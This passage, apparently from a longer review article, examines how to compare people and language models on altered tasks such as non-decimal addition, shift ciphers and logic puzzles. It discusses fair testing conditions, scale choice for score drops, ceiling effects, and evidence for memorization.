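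These results concern models from 2023 and 2024 that had to answer briefly. They show that some alterations greatly lowered those models' scores but lowered people's scores little or not at all, so the alterations were not unreasonable in themselves.

### What people could do with more time

Wu and colleagues thought people might also do worse on the altered tasks if they had a fixed amount of time, but not necessarily if they had ample time to reason and revise. They based this on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they manage to do on a given occasion. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" without having forgotten the past tense of "swim". Wu and colleagues suggested that people similarly have the competence to work under new rules but may need time to show it.

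The main part of their paper reports no human scores on any of the eleven tasks, so the suggestion rests on research about other tasks, which is mixed. Results on matrices and simple letter strings fit the suggestion well. But people do score lower in the research on syllogisms, which is the closest match to one of the paper's own tasks, logical deduction from premises that contradict common sense.

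On the Wason task, people who took longer were more accurate. Lampinen and colleagues separately analyzed the slowest 15 percent, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem. This group did better than chance when the rule was realistic but stayed close to chance when it was arbitrary, so extra time was not enough for most of them. This evidence is limited because people chose how long to spend and there were too few slow participants to detect a modest benefit. A better experiment would randomly assign people a short or long time limit.

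Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run on addition in base 9. Adults who have never used base 9 would probably be slow and make many mistakes when adding in their heads, but do much better with a pencil and a few minutes to practice. Without the data, nobody can say how a typical adult's drop would compare with GPT-4's 60-point drop.

Wu and colleagues conceded that it is arguable whether the models got the same allowance as people. The phrase "Let's think step by step" let a model write out its working, but they scored only one answer to each question. They suggested that worked examples might count as a larger allowance, and pointed out that a sizeable gap remained even with those. But worked examples mainly show the solver a method and don't provide time to check the work. Longer reasoning comes closer to that, and so do repeated attempts, like the 32 that each model had in the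 base-7 experiments. Repeated attempts still differ from time to revise, because a person has to decide which answer to hand in, while a model got credit if any of its 32 answers was right.

A model's mistakes, like people's, can come from limits on performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish between performance and competence in machines, as psychologists do in infants and animals. For example, babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers showed babies objects that seemed to float, they stared for longer, which suggests that they had expected the objects to fall.

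The distinction could excuse any failure if used carelessly, but researchers can test whether it applies by naming the limit and removing it. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees and children really do differ in their capacity for language. For shuffled alphabets, the proposed limit was counting. Webb and colleagues removed it by letting GPT-4 run code, and found that the model then did about as well as people.

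### Conditions for a fair comparison

People and models can work on the same puzzles under quite different conditions. The table lists some of these mismatches in the studies described above and ways to correct them.

| Condition | Mismatch | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The models in the children's study got a worked example that people did not | Give both the same examples, for the default and altered versions alike |
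| Practice | People solved a sample matrix and saw its solution, and the models did not | Put the same sample and solution in the prompt |
| Presentation | People saw Greek letters, while models saw names such as "alpha" | Test people on the written names too |
| Time | Models in the children's study had to answer within ten tokens | Let models reason at length, or make people answer at once |
| Tools | People could look back at the alphabet, while one version of GPT-4 could run code | Compare people with paper to models that write out their working |
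| Exclusions | Researchers removed people who failed attention checks but kept every model answer | Apply an equivalent check to each run of the model |

Testing people and models under identical conditions isn't always fair. For the letter-string puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell tried giving the models a prompt much like the instructions for people, including a solved example. All three models did better with a short prompt that another team had written, so Lewis and Mitchell used that one. This choice favored the models, which makes the drops in their scores harder to attribute to the prompt's wording.

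Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer. One is to put human limits on machines. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) call it a dog, although people don't notice the changes. When researchers first passed the pictures through a model of the human retina, they could fool the classifier only with changes that looked doglike to people too. Another way is to put machine limits on people. Some classifiers label a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle, which seems less absurd given that they must choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

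To match working conditions on altered tasks, researchers could make people answer immediately, without notes, and compare them with a model that can't write out its reasoning. A second group, with paper and no time limit, could be compared with a model that reasons at length. If both groups scored about as well on the altered tasks as on the originals, but both versions of the model scored lower, differences in working conditions would explain very little of the gap between people and the model.

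Firestone also proposes giving each solver a task that suits it. Researchers had tested people to find the smallest piece of a photograph from which people could still recognize the object. When the researchers trimmed the piece slightly further, people's accuracy collapsed while classifiers' accuracy declined gradually, which seemed to show a basic difference between human and machine vision. But when another team chose pieces by testing a classifier instead, that classifier's accuracy collapsed in the same way.

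The same bias arises when a tester chooses problems because a model fails them. Suppose people and a model each solve 80 percent of a large set of puzzles, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the puzzles the model failed, the model scores zero while people still score about 80 percent. Keeping only the puzzles people failed would make the model look far better. Similarly, a tester who tries twenty changed rules and publishes the three with the largest drops compares the model's weakest points with people's average. One safeguard is to report every alteration tried, as Lewis and Mitchell did with the symbol matrices, where the models' scores hardly dropped. Another is to choose the items before testing any solver.

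Exclusion rules can make the human drop look smaller than it is. Stevenson and colleagues kept only adults who answered more than 80 percent of the 15 puzzles, which removed 6 of the 68 they had recruited. The rule was sensible and set in advance, but it would also have excluded someone who solved the ten Latin and Greek puzzles and then gave up on the symbols, which is the kind of drop the study was meant to detect. Basing exclusions on the default items alone, or on separate attention checks, avoids the problem. Fatigue can make the human drop look larger. As *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, algorithms don't tire, so people who always see the altered items last may do worse on them for a reason that doesn't apply to models. Varying the order deals with both fatigue and practice.

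These comparisons matter only if someone tests people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. The dispute over GSM-Symbolic probably included an example of this bias. Mirzadeh and colleagues held that someone who understands a school arithmetic problem should solve every version of it, but they gave no human scores.

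### Comparing drops from different starting points

Whether people or a model do worse when a task is altered can depend on how the drop is measured. Suppose people's accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent when the rule changes, and a model's falls from 98 to 90 percent. The model lost 8 points and people lost 10, but the model's error rate rose fivefold, from 2 to 10 percent, while people's rose by only half, from 20 to 30 percent.

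Log-odds are one way of taking the starting point into account. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so a score of 80 percent corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

People's log-odds fall from ln(80/20), or 1.39, to ln(70/30), or 0.85, a drop of 0.54. The model's log-odds fall from ln(98/2), or 3.89, to ln(90/10), or 2.20, a drop of 1.69. On this scale the model's drop is about three times as large as people's.

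| Measure | People, 80% to 70% | Model, 98% to 90% | Larger drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 10 | 8 | People |
| Share of correct answers lost | 12.5% | 8.2% | People |
| Increase in errors | 1.5 times | 5 times | Model |
| Log-odds lost | 0.54 | 1.69 | Model |

Which measure is right depends on how the altered rule causes mistakes. Under the step model from earlier, in which a solution with $k$ steps succeeds with probability $r^k$, the same four scores can support either answer. If the new rule adds one requirement, such as noticing that the rule has changed, and changes nothing else, then people meet it 87.5 percent of the time (70/80) and the model 91.8 percent of the time (90/98), so the model is better at it. If the new rule instead makes the whole solution longer, with each step as reliable as before, then people's scores imply 1.6 times as many steps and the model's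 imply 5.2 times as many, so the model's solution must have lengthened by a much larger factor.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, illustrated this problem with an imaginary memory experiment in which recall declines more over time in one condition than in another. The larger decline doesn't necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition, because the relation between recall scores and the quality of the stored information may be a curve. Loftus drew four possible relations. With two of them, information was lost faster in the condition with the larger decline in recall. With the third, it was lost equally fast in both conditions, and with the fourth, it was lost more slowly in the condition with the larger decline.

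*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example. On a 100-kilometer trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometers an hour saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. The two increases are equal when measured in speed but not in time, and both measures are valid.

Loftus showed that a difference between two drops is safe to interpret if the scores cross over, meaning that the solver who is ahead on one version is behind on the other. Stretching or compressing the scale can change the size of a gap, but not which score is higher. The example with 80, 70, 98 and 90 percent has no crossover, since the model is ahead both times. The digit matrices do have one, since GPT-4 was 9.5 points ahead of people with the blank in its usual corner and 29.4 points behind when the blank moved. Even if the curve linking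 ability to scores differs between people and models, GPT-4 got worse and people did not.

Another solution is to compare solvers that start from the same level. If two solvers score equally on the default version, the one that scores lower on the altered version has dropped more on any scale. In the children's study, adults and GPT-4o began only 3 points apart with Latin letters and ended 41 points apart with symbols. The children and Gemma-2 27B began 2 points apart and ended 53 apart. Changing the scale is unlikely to eliminate those gaps. Where starting levels differ, a tester can make the problems longer for the stronger solver, as long as the default and altered versions still match each other.

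### Ceilings and small samples

A ceiling is a score so close to the maximum that the test can't show differences in ability. Someone who can just manage two-digit sums and someone who could add ten-digit numbers may both score 98 percent on a two-digit test. If the altered rule makes both somewhat worse, the weaker one's score falls, but the stronger one's may not change. So an unchanged score near 100 percent is weak evidence that the altered rule didn't affect the solver. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, where a solver who is already guessing can't do much worse.

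Log-odds don't fix this, and near the ceiling they are very sensitive to single answers. On a test of 100 questions, the difference between 98 and 99 correct answers is 0.70 in log-odds, which is more than the human drop in the example. A single slip or an error in the answer key could account for it. At 100 percent, the log-odds are infinite. The best remedy is to use harder items, so that neither solver starts near the ceiling or the floor.

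Researchers also need to test the difference between the two drops directly. It isn't enough that the model's drop is statistically significant and people's isn't, because the two drops could still be about the same size. In log-odds, the comparison is

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{Altered} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{Model} + \beta_3 \cdot \text{Altered} \times \text{Model}$$

*Altered* is 1 for altered items and 0 for default ones, and *Model* is 1 for the model and 0 for people. The human drop is $-\beta_1$, and $\beta_3$, which is −1.16 in the example, measures how much further the model fell. A full analysis would also account for differences between items and between people, as the mixed model for GSM-Symbolic did for templates.

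Lewis and Mitchell's experiment with stories shows how uncertain $\beta_3$ can be. In each of 18 problems, the solver read a short story and chose which of two others was more analogous to it. In one problem, a mule can't reach some pears that he suspects are rotten, and in the matching story a girl can't afford some records that she expects to be bad. The matching stories often resembled the originals sentence by sentence, which could give the answer away, so Lewis and Mitchell rewrote them to remove the resemblance.

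GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86 to 72 percent, and people's fell from 78 to 70. Since people dropped too, the resemblance had probably been helping both. GPT-4's drop looks about twice as large as people's, both in percentage points (14 against 8) and in log-odds (0.87 against 0.44). But GPT-4 gave only 36 answers to each version, so the margin of error on the 0.43 difference in log-odds is roughly 1.2 either way, and it remains unclear whether GPT-4 or people dropped more. The researchers warned that 18 stories were too few to settle this.

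GPT-4 and people differed more clearly when only the order of the choices changed. GPT-4 was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first and on 13 when it came second, and earlier data from Webb, Holyoak and Lu had shown the same tendency. People scored 78 percent either way. Order is irrelevant to the analogy, and changing it doesn't make the problem harder to read or add an unfamiliar rule, so neither can explain GPT-4's drop.

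### When people and models drop by the same amount

If a careful study finds that people and a model start from the same score and drop equally far, it would be wrong to cite the drop as evidence that the model can't reason, unless one is willing to say the same about people. The two may still have dropped for different reasons because, as Firestone notes, similar behavior can come from different underlying processes. A person might lose points on base-9 sums by forgetting a carry, while a model might lose the same number by answering in base 10.

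Wrong answers can also reveal differences between people and models. On the Wason task, people mostly chose the two cards named in the rule, such as D and 3. Models did this less often than people and more often chose a card like F, which is not named in the rule. Lampinen and colleagues caution that these error patterns changed somewhat with the scoring method, and that people clicked on cards while models had to name both in text. In the letter-string study, GPT-4o gave an overly literal answer 13 percent of the time, for example by always replacing the last letter with c. Neither adults nor children gave such answers.

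It also helps to check whether people and models fail on the same items. If two solvers each get 80 percent right and their mistakes are unrelated, both will fail on only about 4 percent of the items. A much larger overlap would suggest that something about those items makes them hard for both. Lampinen and colleagues found that syllogisms people tended to get wrong also tended to be harder for the models, even among problems where belief and logic were related in the same way. The models were also less confident on problems that took people longer.

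Even that much similarity doesn't rule out memorization. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the content effects in models. People and models may both have learned to rely on what is usually true, because it usually gives the right answer. Or models may reproduce mistakes from their training text, which was written by people who accept bad arguments for believable conclusions. In that case, the model's drop would match the human one because the model was reproducing human writing. Comparing scores can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers suggest changing a model's training data and seeing whether the content effects change with it.

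## What evidence would point to memorization

Two explanations that predict the same drop in score often predict different results elsewhere. The table shows what four explanations predict for four things a tester can observe. Each row assumes that its explanation is the only cause of the drop.

| Explanation | Common variants compared with rare ones | Longer problems | Wrong answers | Supplying a side skill |
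|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of stored answers | High scores only where training text often gave the answers | The default score holds up while items are short enough to store, then collapses | Answers to the familiar question | No help, unless it turns the item back into a stored one |
| Condition-specific procedure | High scores on each practiced variant, with no benefit for its neighbors | The default score falls slowly | Default-rule answers, or a mixture of the old and new rules | No help, unless it converts the item to the default version |
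| Greater difficulty | No difference if the work is equal | Both scores fall, and the harder version loses a larger share | Scattered slips, often close to the right answer | Recovery, if the missing skill was the hard part |
| Misunderstood rule | Better where the rule itself is familiar | The altered score stays a fixed share of the default score | Default-rule answers | No help, though restating the rule may help |

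Answers that follow the default rule instead of the altered one do little to distinguish memorization from other explanations. *MatheMagic* (2025) counts such answers on altered arithmetic and attributes them to memorized knowledge, but a model that overlooked the new rule would give the same answers. Helping the model with a secondary skill the task requires is more informative. For example, running code let GPT-4 find positions in a shuffled alphabet. However, such help can also turn a problem back into a familiar one. The best evidence for memorization comes from comparing scores on common and rare variants.

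### Common variants and rare ones

The models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored 82.3 percent in base 8 and 63.0 in base 16, but only 23.4 in base 9 and 38.4 in base 11. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how common the bases are and call it a "memorization-like effect". Difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. Bases 8 and 16 are powers of two, which makes their numbers easier to convert to binary but not easier to add.

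With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored 60.2 percent in base 8 and 56.5 percent in base 11. It also did better on the comprehension check in base 8 (98 percent) than in base 11 (91 percent). A better grasp of the rule could explain the 3.7-point difference in scores, but it could hardly explain the 44-point difference seen without step-by-step prompting.

The compass task contains an even closer match, since swapping north with south takes as much work as swapping east with west. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly in 71 percent of rooms after the north-south swap and in 23 percent after the east-west swap. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the north-south version before, because some programming libraries flip the vertical axis. GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 also did better with north and south swapped, but Claude did better with east and west swapped.

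The guitar results are weaker evidence. Among the altered tunings, GPT-4 did best on drop-D, a popular one that lowers the lowest string from E to D. It gave correct fingerings for 25.8 percent of chords in drop-D and 24.2 percent in a rarer tuning that raises the A string to B, a difference of two chords out of 120. Raising the lowest string from E to F is a smaller change than drop-D, but GPT-4 scored only 12.5 percent in that tuning. Its lower score there than in drop-D is better evidence that familiarity matters more than closeness to the usual tuning.

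A programmer who understands carrying and has worked with base 16 for years will probably add better in base 16 than in base 11, even without stored answers, because practice improves general skills too. But practicing a general skill should also help with similar variants that the solver has never practiced, while stored answers and condition-specific procedures should not.

### How scores fall as numbers get longer

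Given the earlier estimates of GPT-4's accuracy per column, remembered sums could have raised its two-digit score in base 10, as Wu and colleagues suspected. Its scores in the other bases weaken that explanation. If accuracy per column is the same for numbers of any length, the four-digit score should be the square of the two-digit score.

| Base | Two digits (%) | Four digits, predicted (%) | Four digits, actual (%) |
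|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 36.2 | 24.0 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 14.9 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 96.4 | 83.4 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 31.9 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 54.8 | 9.1 |

Accuracy fell further than predicted in base 10, but also in bases 8, 11 and 16, and GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized many base-11 sums. GPT-4 probably added each column less reliably when the numbers were longer, perhaps because longer numbers are harder to convert to base 10. It may have recalled some short base-10 sums, but recall isn't needed to explain these scores.

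GPT-4's base-9 addition scores count against misunderstanding as the whole explanation. If GPT-4 had overlooked the words "base 9" in a fixed share of prompts and otherwise added normally, its base-9 score would have stayed the same share of its base-10 score at every number length. Instead, the share fell from 39 percent with two digits to 37 percent with three and 18 percent with four.

Base 16 also lost its advantage over base 9 on four-digit sums. Two-digit base-16 numbers are especially common because each represents one byte of computer memory, so familiarity may have helped mainly with short numbers. That would suggest something narrower than a general method for base 16. Base 16's larger table of digit sums could also have caused more mistakes as the number of columns grew.

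### Models that do well on both versions

If models relied only on recall, there would be no reason to expect those with higher default scores to also score higher on altered tasks. In the card game SET, GPT-4, Claude, PaLM-2 and GPT-3.5 found the missing card in 100, 64, 62 and 37 percent of ordinary problems, respectively. With one matching rule inverted, they scored 61, 35, 13 and 7 percent, so their ranking stayed the same. Stored solutions to ordinary SET problems would help little under the inverted rule, so the better models probably had some ability that carried over.

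Wu and colleagues found this tendency in most of their tasks and concluded that ordinary tests remain useful. They note that the correlation need not be causal. A larger model trained on more text might have both more stored answers and better general skills.

In the compass task, GPT-4 did better than PaLM-2 under the usual compass, but with the compass rotated by 180 degrees, PaLM-2 scored 91 percent and GPT-4 scored 9 percent. This may be because the two models had different training data. Wu and colleagues also cite the explanation in *Inverse Scaling* that larger models rely more on their training text when a task contradicts it.

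### Equally hard tasks that differ in frequency

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares pairs of tasks that seem equally complex but differ greatly in how often they appear in web text. One task is decoding shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 3 turns "cat" into "fdw". Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are by far the most common, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when it was not prompted to work step by step.

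| Common task | Rarer task | Common (%) | Rarer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | Decode a shift of 2 | 76 | 2 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Translate into an invented version with a different ending | 39 | 13 |
| Join the first letters of seven words | Join the second letters | 76 | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33 | 0 |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 80 | 32 |

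Sorting numbers served as a control. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order appeared about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while descending order appeared only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82 percent correct in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order).

Some of the pairs may not be equally hard. A solver might sort words in reverse by sorting them normally and then reversing the list, which adds a step. Joining second letters requires knowing how words are spelled, though GPT-4 spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 test words correctly. The two formulas are better matched. When McCoy and colleagues chose inputs that gave both formulas the same answers, GPT-4 scored 44 percent on the temperature formula and still zero on the other.

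The ciphers provide the strongest evidence. GPT-4 scored 82 percent with a shift of 1, 2 percent with a shift of 2, and 76 percent with a shift of 3. Difficulty can't easily explain this, because if longer shifts were harder, the score for a shift of 2 should lie between the other two. Practice with a general skill can't easily explain it either, because someone who had learned to count along the alphabet from shifts of 1 and 3 should also manage a shift of 2.

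GPT-4 is also unlikely to have recalled whole answers. The messages were sentences from a news site, and few if any would have appeared online in cipher. GPT-4 could have learned the 26 letter pairs for a shift of 3, or the enciphered forms of many common words, and used them to decode new sentences. Decoding with either would be a condition-specific procedure. Recall is more plausible for the temperature formula, since many web pages give the same temperature in both units.

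McCoy and colleagues claimed only that GPT-4 performed worse on the rare tasks, not that it was incapable of them. They expected that better prompts could raise its scores.

### Right answers after wrong working

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024), GPT-4 decoded seven-letter strings written in shift ciphers. It scored zero on most of the 25 shifts when it answered directly, but averaged 32 percent across all of them when it wrote down one letter at a time.

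Memorization and imperfect reasoning would produce different patterns of accuracy across the shifts. A model that had memorized common ciphers should do best with a shift of 13, while a model that counts along the alphabet and sometimes makes mistakes should do worse as the count gets longer. Because it can count in either direction, a shift of $k$ needs only $\min(k, 26-k)$ steps, so 13 needs the most.

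GPT-4's accuracy at decoding shift ciphers fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and rose again from 20 to 25, but it also jumped at 13, the shift that takes the most steps to decode. Accuracy was higher when the answer was a likely word, such as "shrines", than when it was a nonsense string, such as "jsxrouw". In a regression, how common the shift is, how many steps it takes and how likely the answer is each had a separate effect. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

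GPT-4's working gives further evidence, because the model sometimes wrote down wrong letters but still gave the right final answer. The table shows how often its final answer was right when its letters were wrong.

| Type of answer | Shift of 4 (%) | Shift of 13 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely words | 46 | 65 |
| Nonsense strings | 1 | 23 |

When the answers were likely words, GPT-4 could have corrected the spelling without knowing anything about the cipher. That wouldn't work for nonsense strings, so its score of 23 percent on them with a shift of 13 suggests that it had another way to get from the coded text to the answer. Prabhakar and colleagues propose that it relied on memorization. GPT-4 could have memorized pairs of letters or short groups of letters, though it could hardly have memorized solutions to the nonsense strings themselves.

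When the researchers also listed each letter's position in the alphabet in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy improved but still peaked at 13. When they replaced the letters with numbers, its accuracy was nearly perfect, so GPT-4 could do the arithmetic and much of its trouble came from working with letters. That difficulty explains why accuracy improved, but it doesn't explain the peak at 13.

### What changed with reasoning models

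In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the earlier pairs of tasks. The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions, scoring 100 percent on first-letter acronyms and 99.9 percent on second-letter ones. A difference might not show up in scores this high, so the researchers made the sorting and cipher tasks harder.

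When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It decoded shift ciphers of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did better with 13 when the answer was less likely.

It also used far more tokens to decode the rare cipher and to join second letters. Its accuracy hardly changed, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed this difference. On the other three pairs, it used about the same number of tokens for both versions. Taking longer on a rare version but still getting it right suggests that the model has a method that works for both versions but has had less practice using it on one.

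Later results confirm that models can learn more than the common shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on likely seven-letter words in all 25 shifts. A model that could decode only shifts of 1, 3 and 13 would average at most 12 percent. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 44 percent, GPT-4o 80 percent, and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, 98 percent. When the prompt asked for a strategy first, o3-mini averaged only 25 percent, largely because it gave answers in the wrong format.

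### Measuring memorization more directly

The studies discussed so far had to guess what the models had seen in training. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this by training models on puzzles of their own. The puzzles are about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, if A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights", then A is a knight and B is a knave. If B instead says "At least one of us is a knight", the answer is reversed.

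The researchers trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. They then changed a statement, or part of one, in each puzzle so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed similar. Their memorization score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original version but not in the changed one:

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR})$$

*Acc* is accuracy on the original puzzles, and *CR* is the share of those solved puzzles that the model also solves after the change.

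A positive score doesn't prove memorization, because a careless solver may get one version right and the other wrong. If it solves each version with probability $p$, independently, its expected score is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25 percent. The trained models scored about 50 percent on training puzzles with eight people, which random mistakes can't explain if the two versions are equally hard.

The models also had higher accuracy and higher memorization scores on the training puzzles than on new ones. The same program generated both sets, so the new puzzles should have been no harder, stranger or less clear. This is the clearest evidence of memorization in any of these studies, though it comes from models trained repeatedly on the same puzzles.

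Those models were also learning to solve new puzzles. Training on one size of puzzle generally improved their scores on other sizes. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles before training. After training on the answers to 10,000 of them, with no reasoning shown, it solved 52 percent of new ones. There are about $10^{24}$ such puzzles, so it could not have stored them all. A model can therefore have a high memorization score and still solve new problems.

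The memorization score can also be misleading. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, accuracy fell almost to zero and Llama3-8B's score was about 80 percent. The researchers suggest that the models may have kept assuming that knights are truthful. If so, the score partly measured a failure to apply the new rule.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, used OLMo 2, an open model with searchable training text. For each token it wrote, they took the 20 most likely candidates $x_i$ and calculated

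$$\text{score} = \rho\big(\{P(x_i)\},\ \{f(x_i)\}\big)$$

where $P(x_i)$ is the probability the model gave a candidate, $f(x_i)$ is how often that candidate follows the preceding words in the training text, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. A score of 1 means that the model ranked the candidates exactly by frequency. Two similar scores use influential words from the question and from earlier in the answer, and the main results use the highest of the three.

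In one example, the model miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote that one kind was "appearing 5 times". The wrong number had a score of 0.81, because "appearing 5" is common in the training text.

The researchers also tested rarer versions of four tasks. For school mathematics problems, they used longer numbers, decimals or binary, and accuracy fell from 82.0 to 25.6 percent. Memorization scores were higher on the rarer version of every task except counting. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on the ordinary versions, but lower scores on the rarer versions. Li and colleagues conclude that the model falls back on common patterns when a problem is unfamiliar. Memorization could then widen the drop by helping on the default task and causing mistakes on the variant.

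This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because writing a common phrase isn't the same as recalling a stored answer. The rarer versions were also harder, since binary arithmetic with long numbers takes a lot of work, and a model that had already made an error might produce common phrases afterwards. However, the scores are somewhat related to mistakes. In the faulty steps, the highest-scoring token was wrong about 31 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for a randomly chosen token.

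### When a small drop hides memorization

A small drop can also make a model's methods look more general than they are. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure how rare their variants were in the training data. For example, the web probably contains upside-down drawings of some of the objects they used, so the drop could be larger for a change that was absent from the training data. Even renaming every symbol doesn't guarantee novelty, since Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized several of the renamed planning problems.

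A model can also convert some variants back to the default version, as with the logic problem about headphones. Wu and colleagues distinguish these variants from changes that affect the whole task, such as a new number base. In their invented version of Python, a model might try subtracting 1 from every position. This works for lists but not for dictionaries, which look up items by label, so a label of 3 must stay 3. In the drawing task, a model could draw the object normally and then rotate it with a single command, so the prompt banned such commands. The researchers found no good way to prevent conversion in the logic problems.

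Recognizing that a problem can be converted into a familiar one is a real ability, but the rest of the solution may still come from memory. To check, a tester could apply the same change to well-known problems and to new ones of equal difficulty. If a model solves 80 percent of the altered well-known problems but only 50 percent of the altered new ones, it is probably using its memory of the originals.

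As in the programming task, items that the change barely affects can hide a drop on other items. GPT-4's accuracy at drawing objects with a usual orientation, such as houses, fell from 93 to 41 percent when it had to draw them upside down. For objects without a usual orientation, its accuracy fell only from 76 to 63 percent.

The prompt format can reverse a drop in score. When OLMo 2 answered directly, it capitalized 87.5 percent of book titles correctly under the usual instruction, but only 47.8 percent under a rarer instruction about the last word. When it worked step by step, it scored 26.7 percent on the usual task and 53.1 percent on the rarer one. Li and colleagues explain that the model could retrieve well-known titles directly, but that writing out the steps gave it more chances to make mistakes. A tester who used only the step-by-step prompt might therefore have missed the role of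 memory in the usual task.
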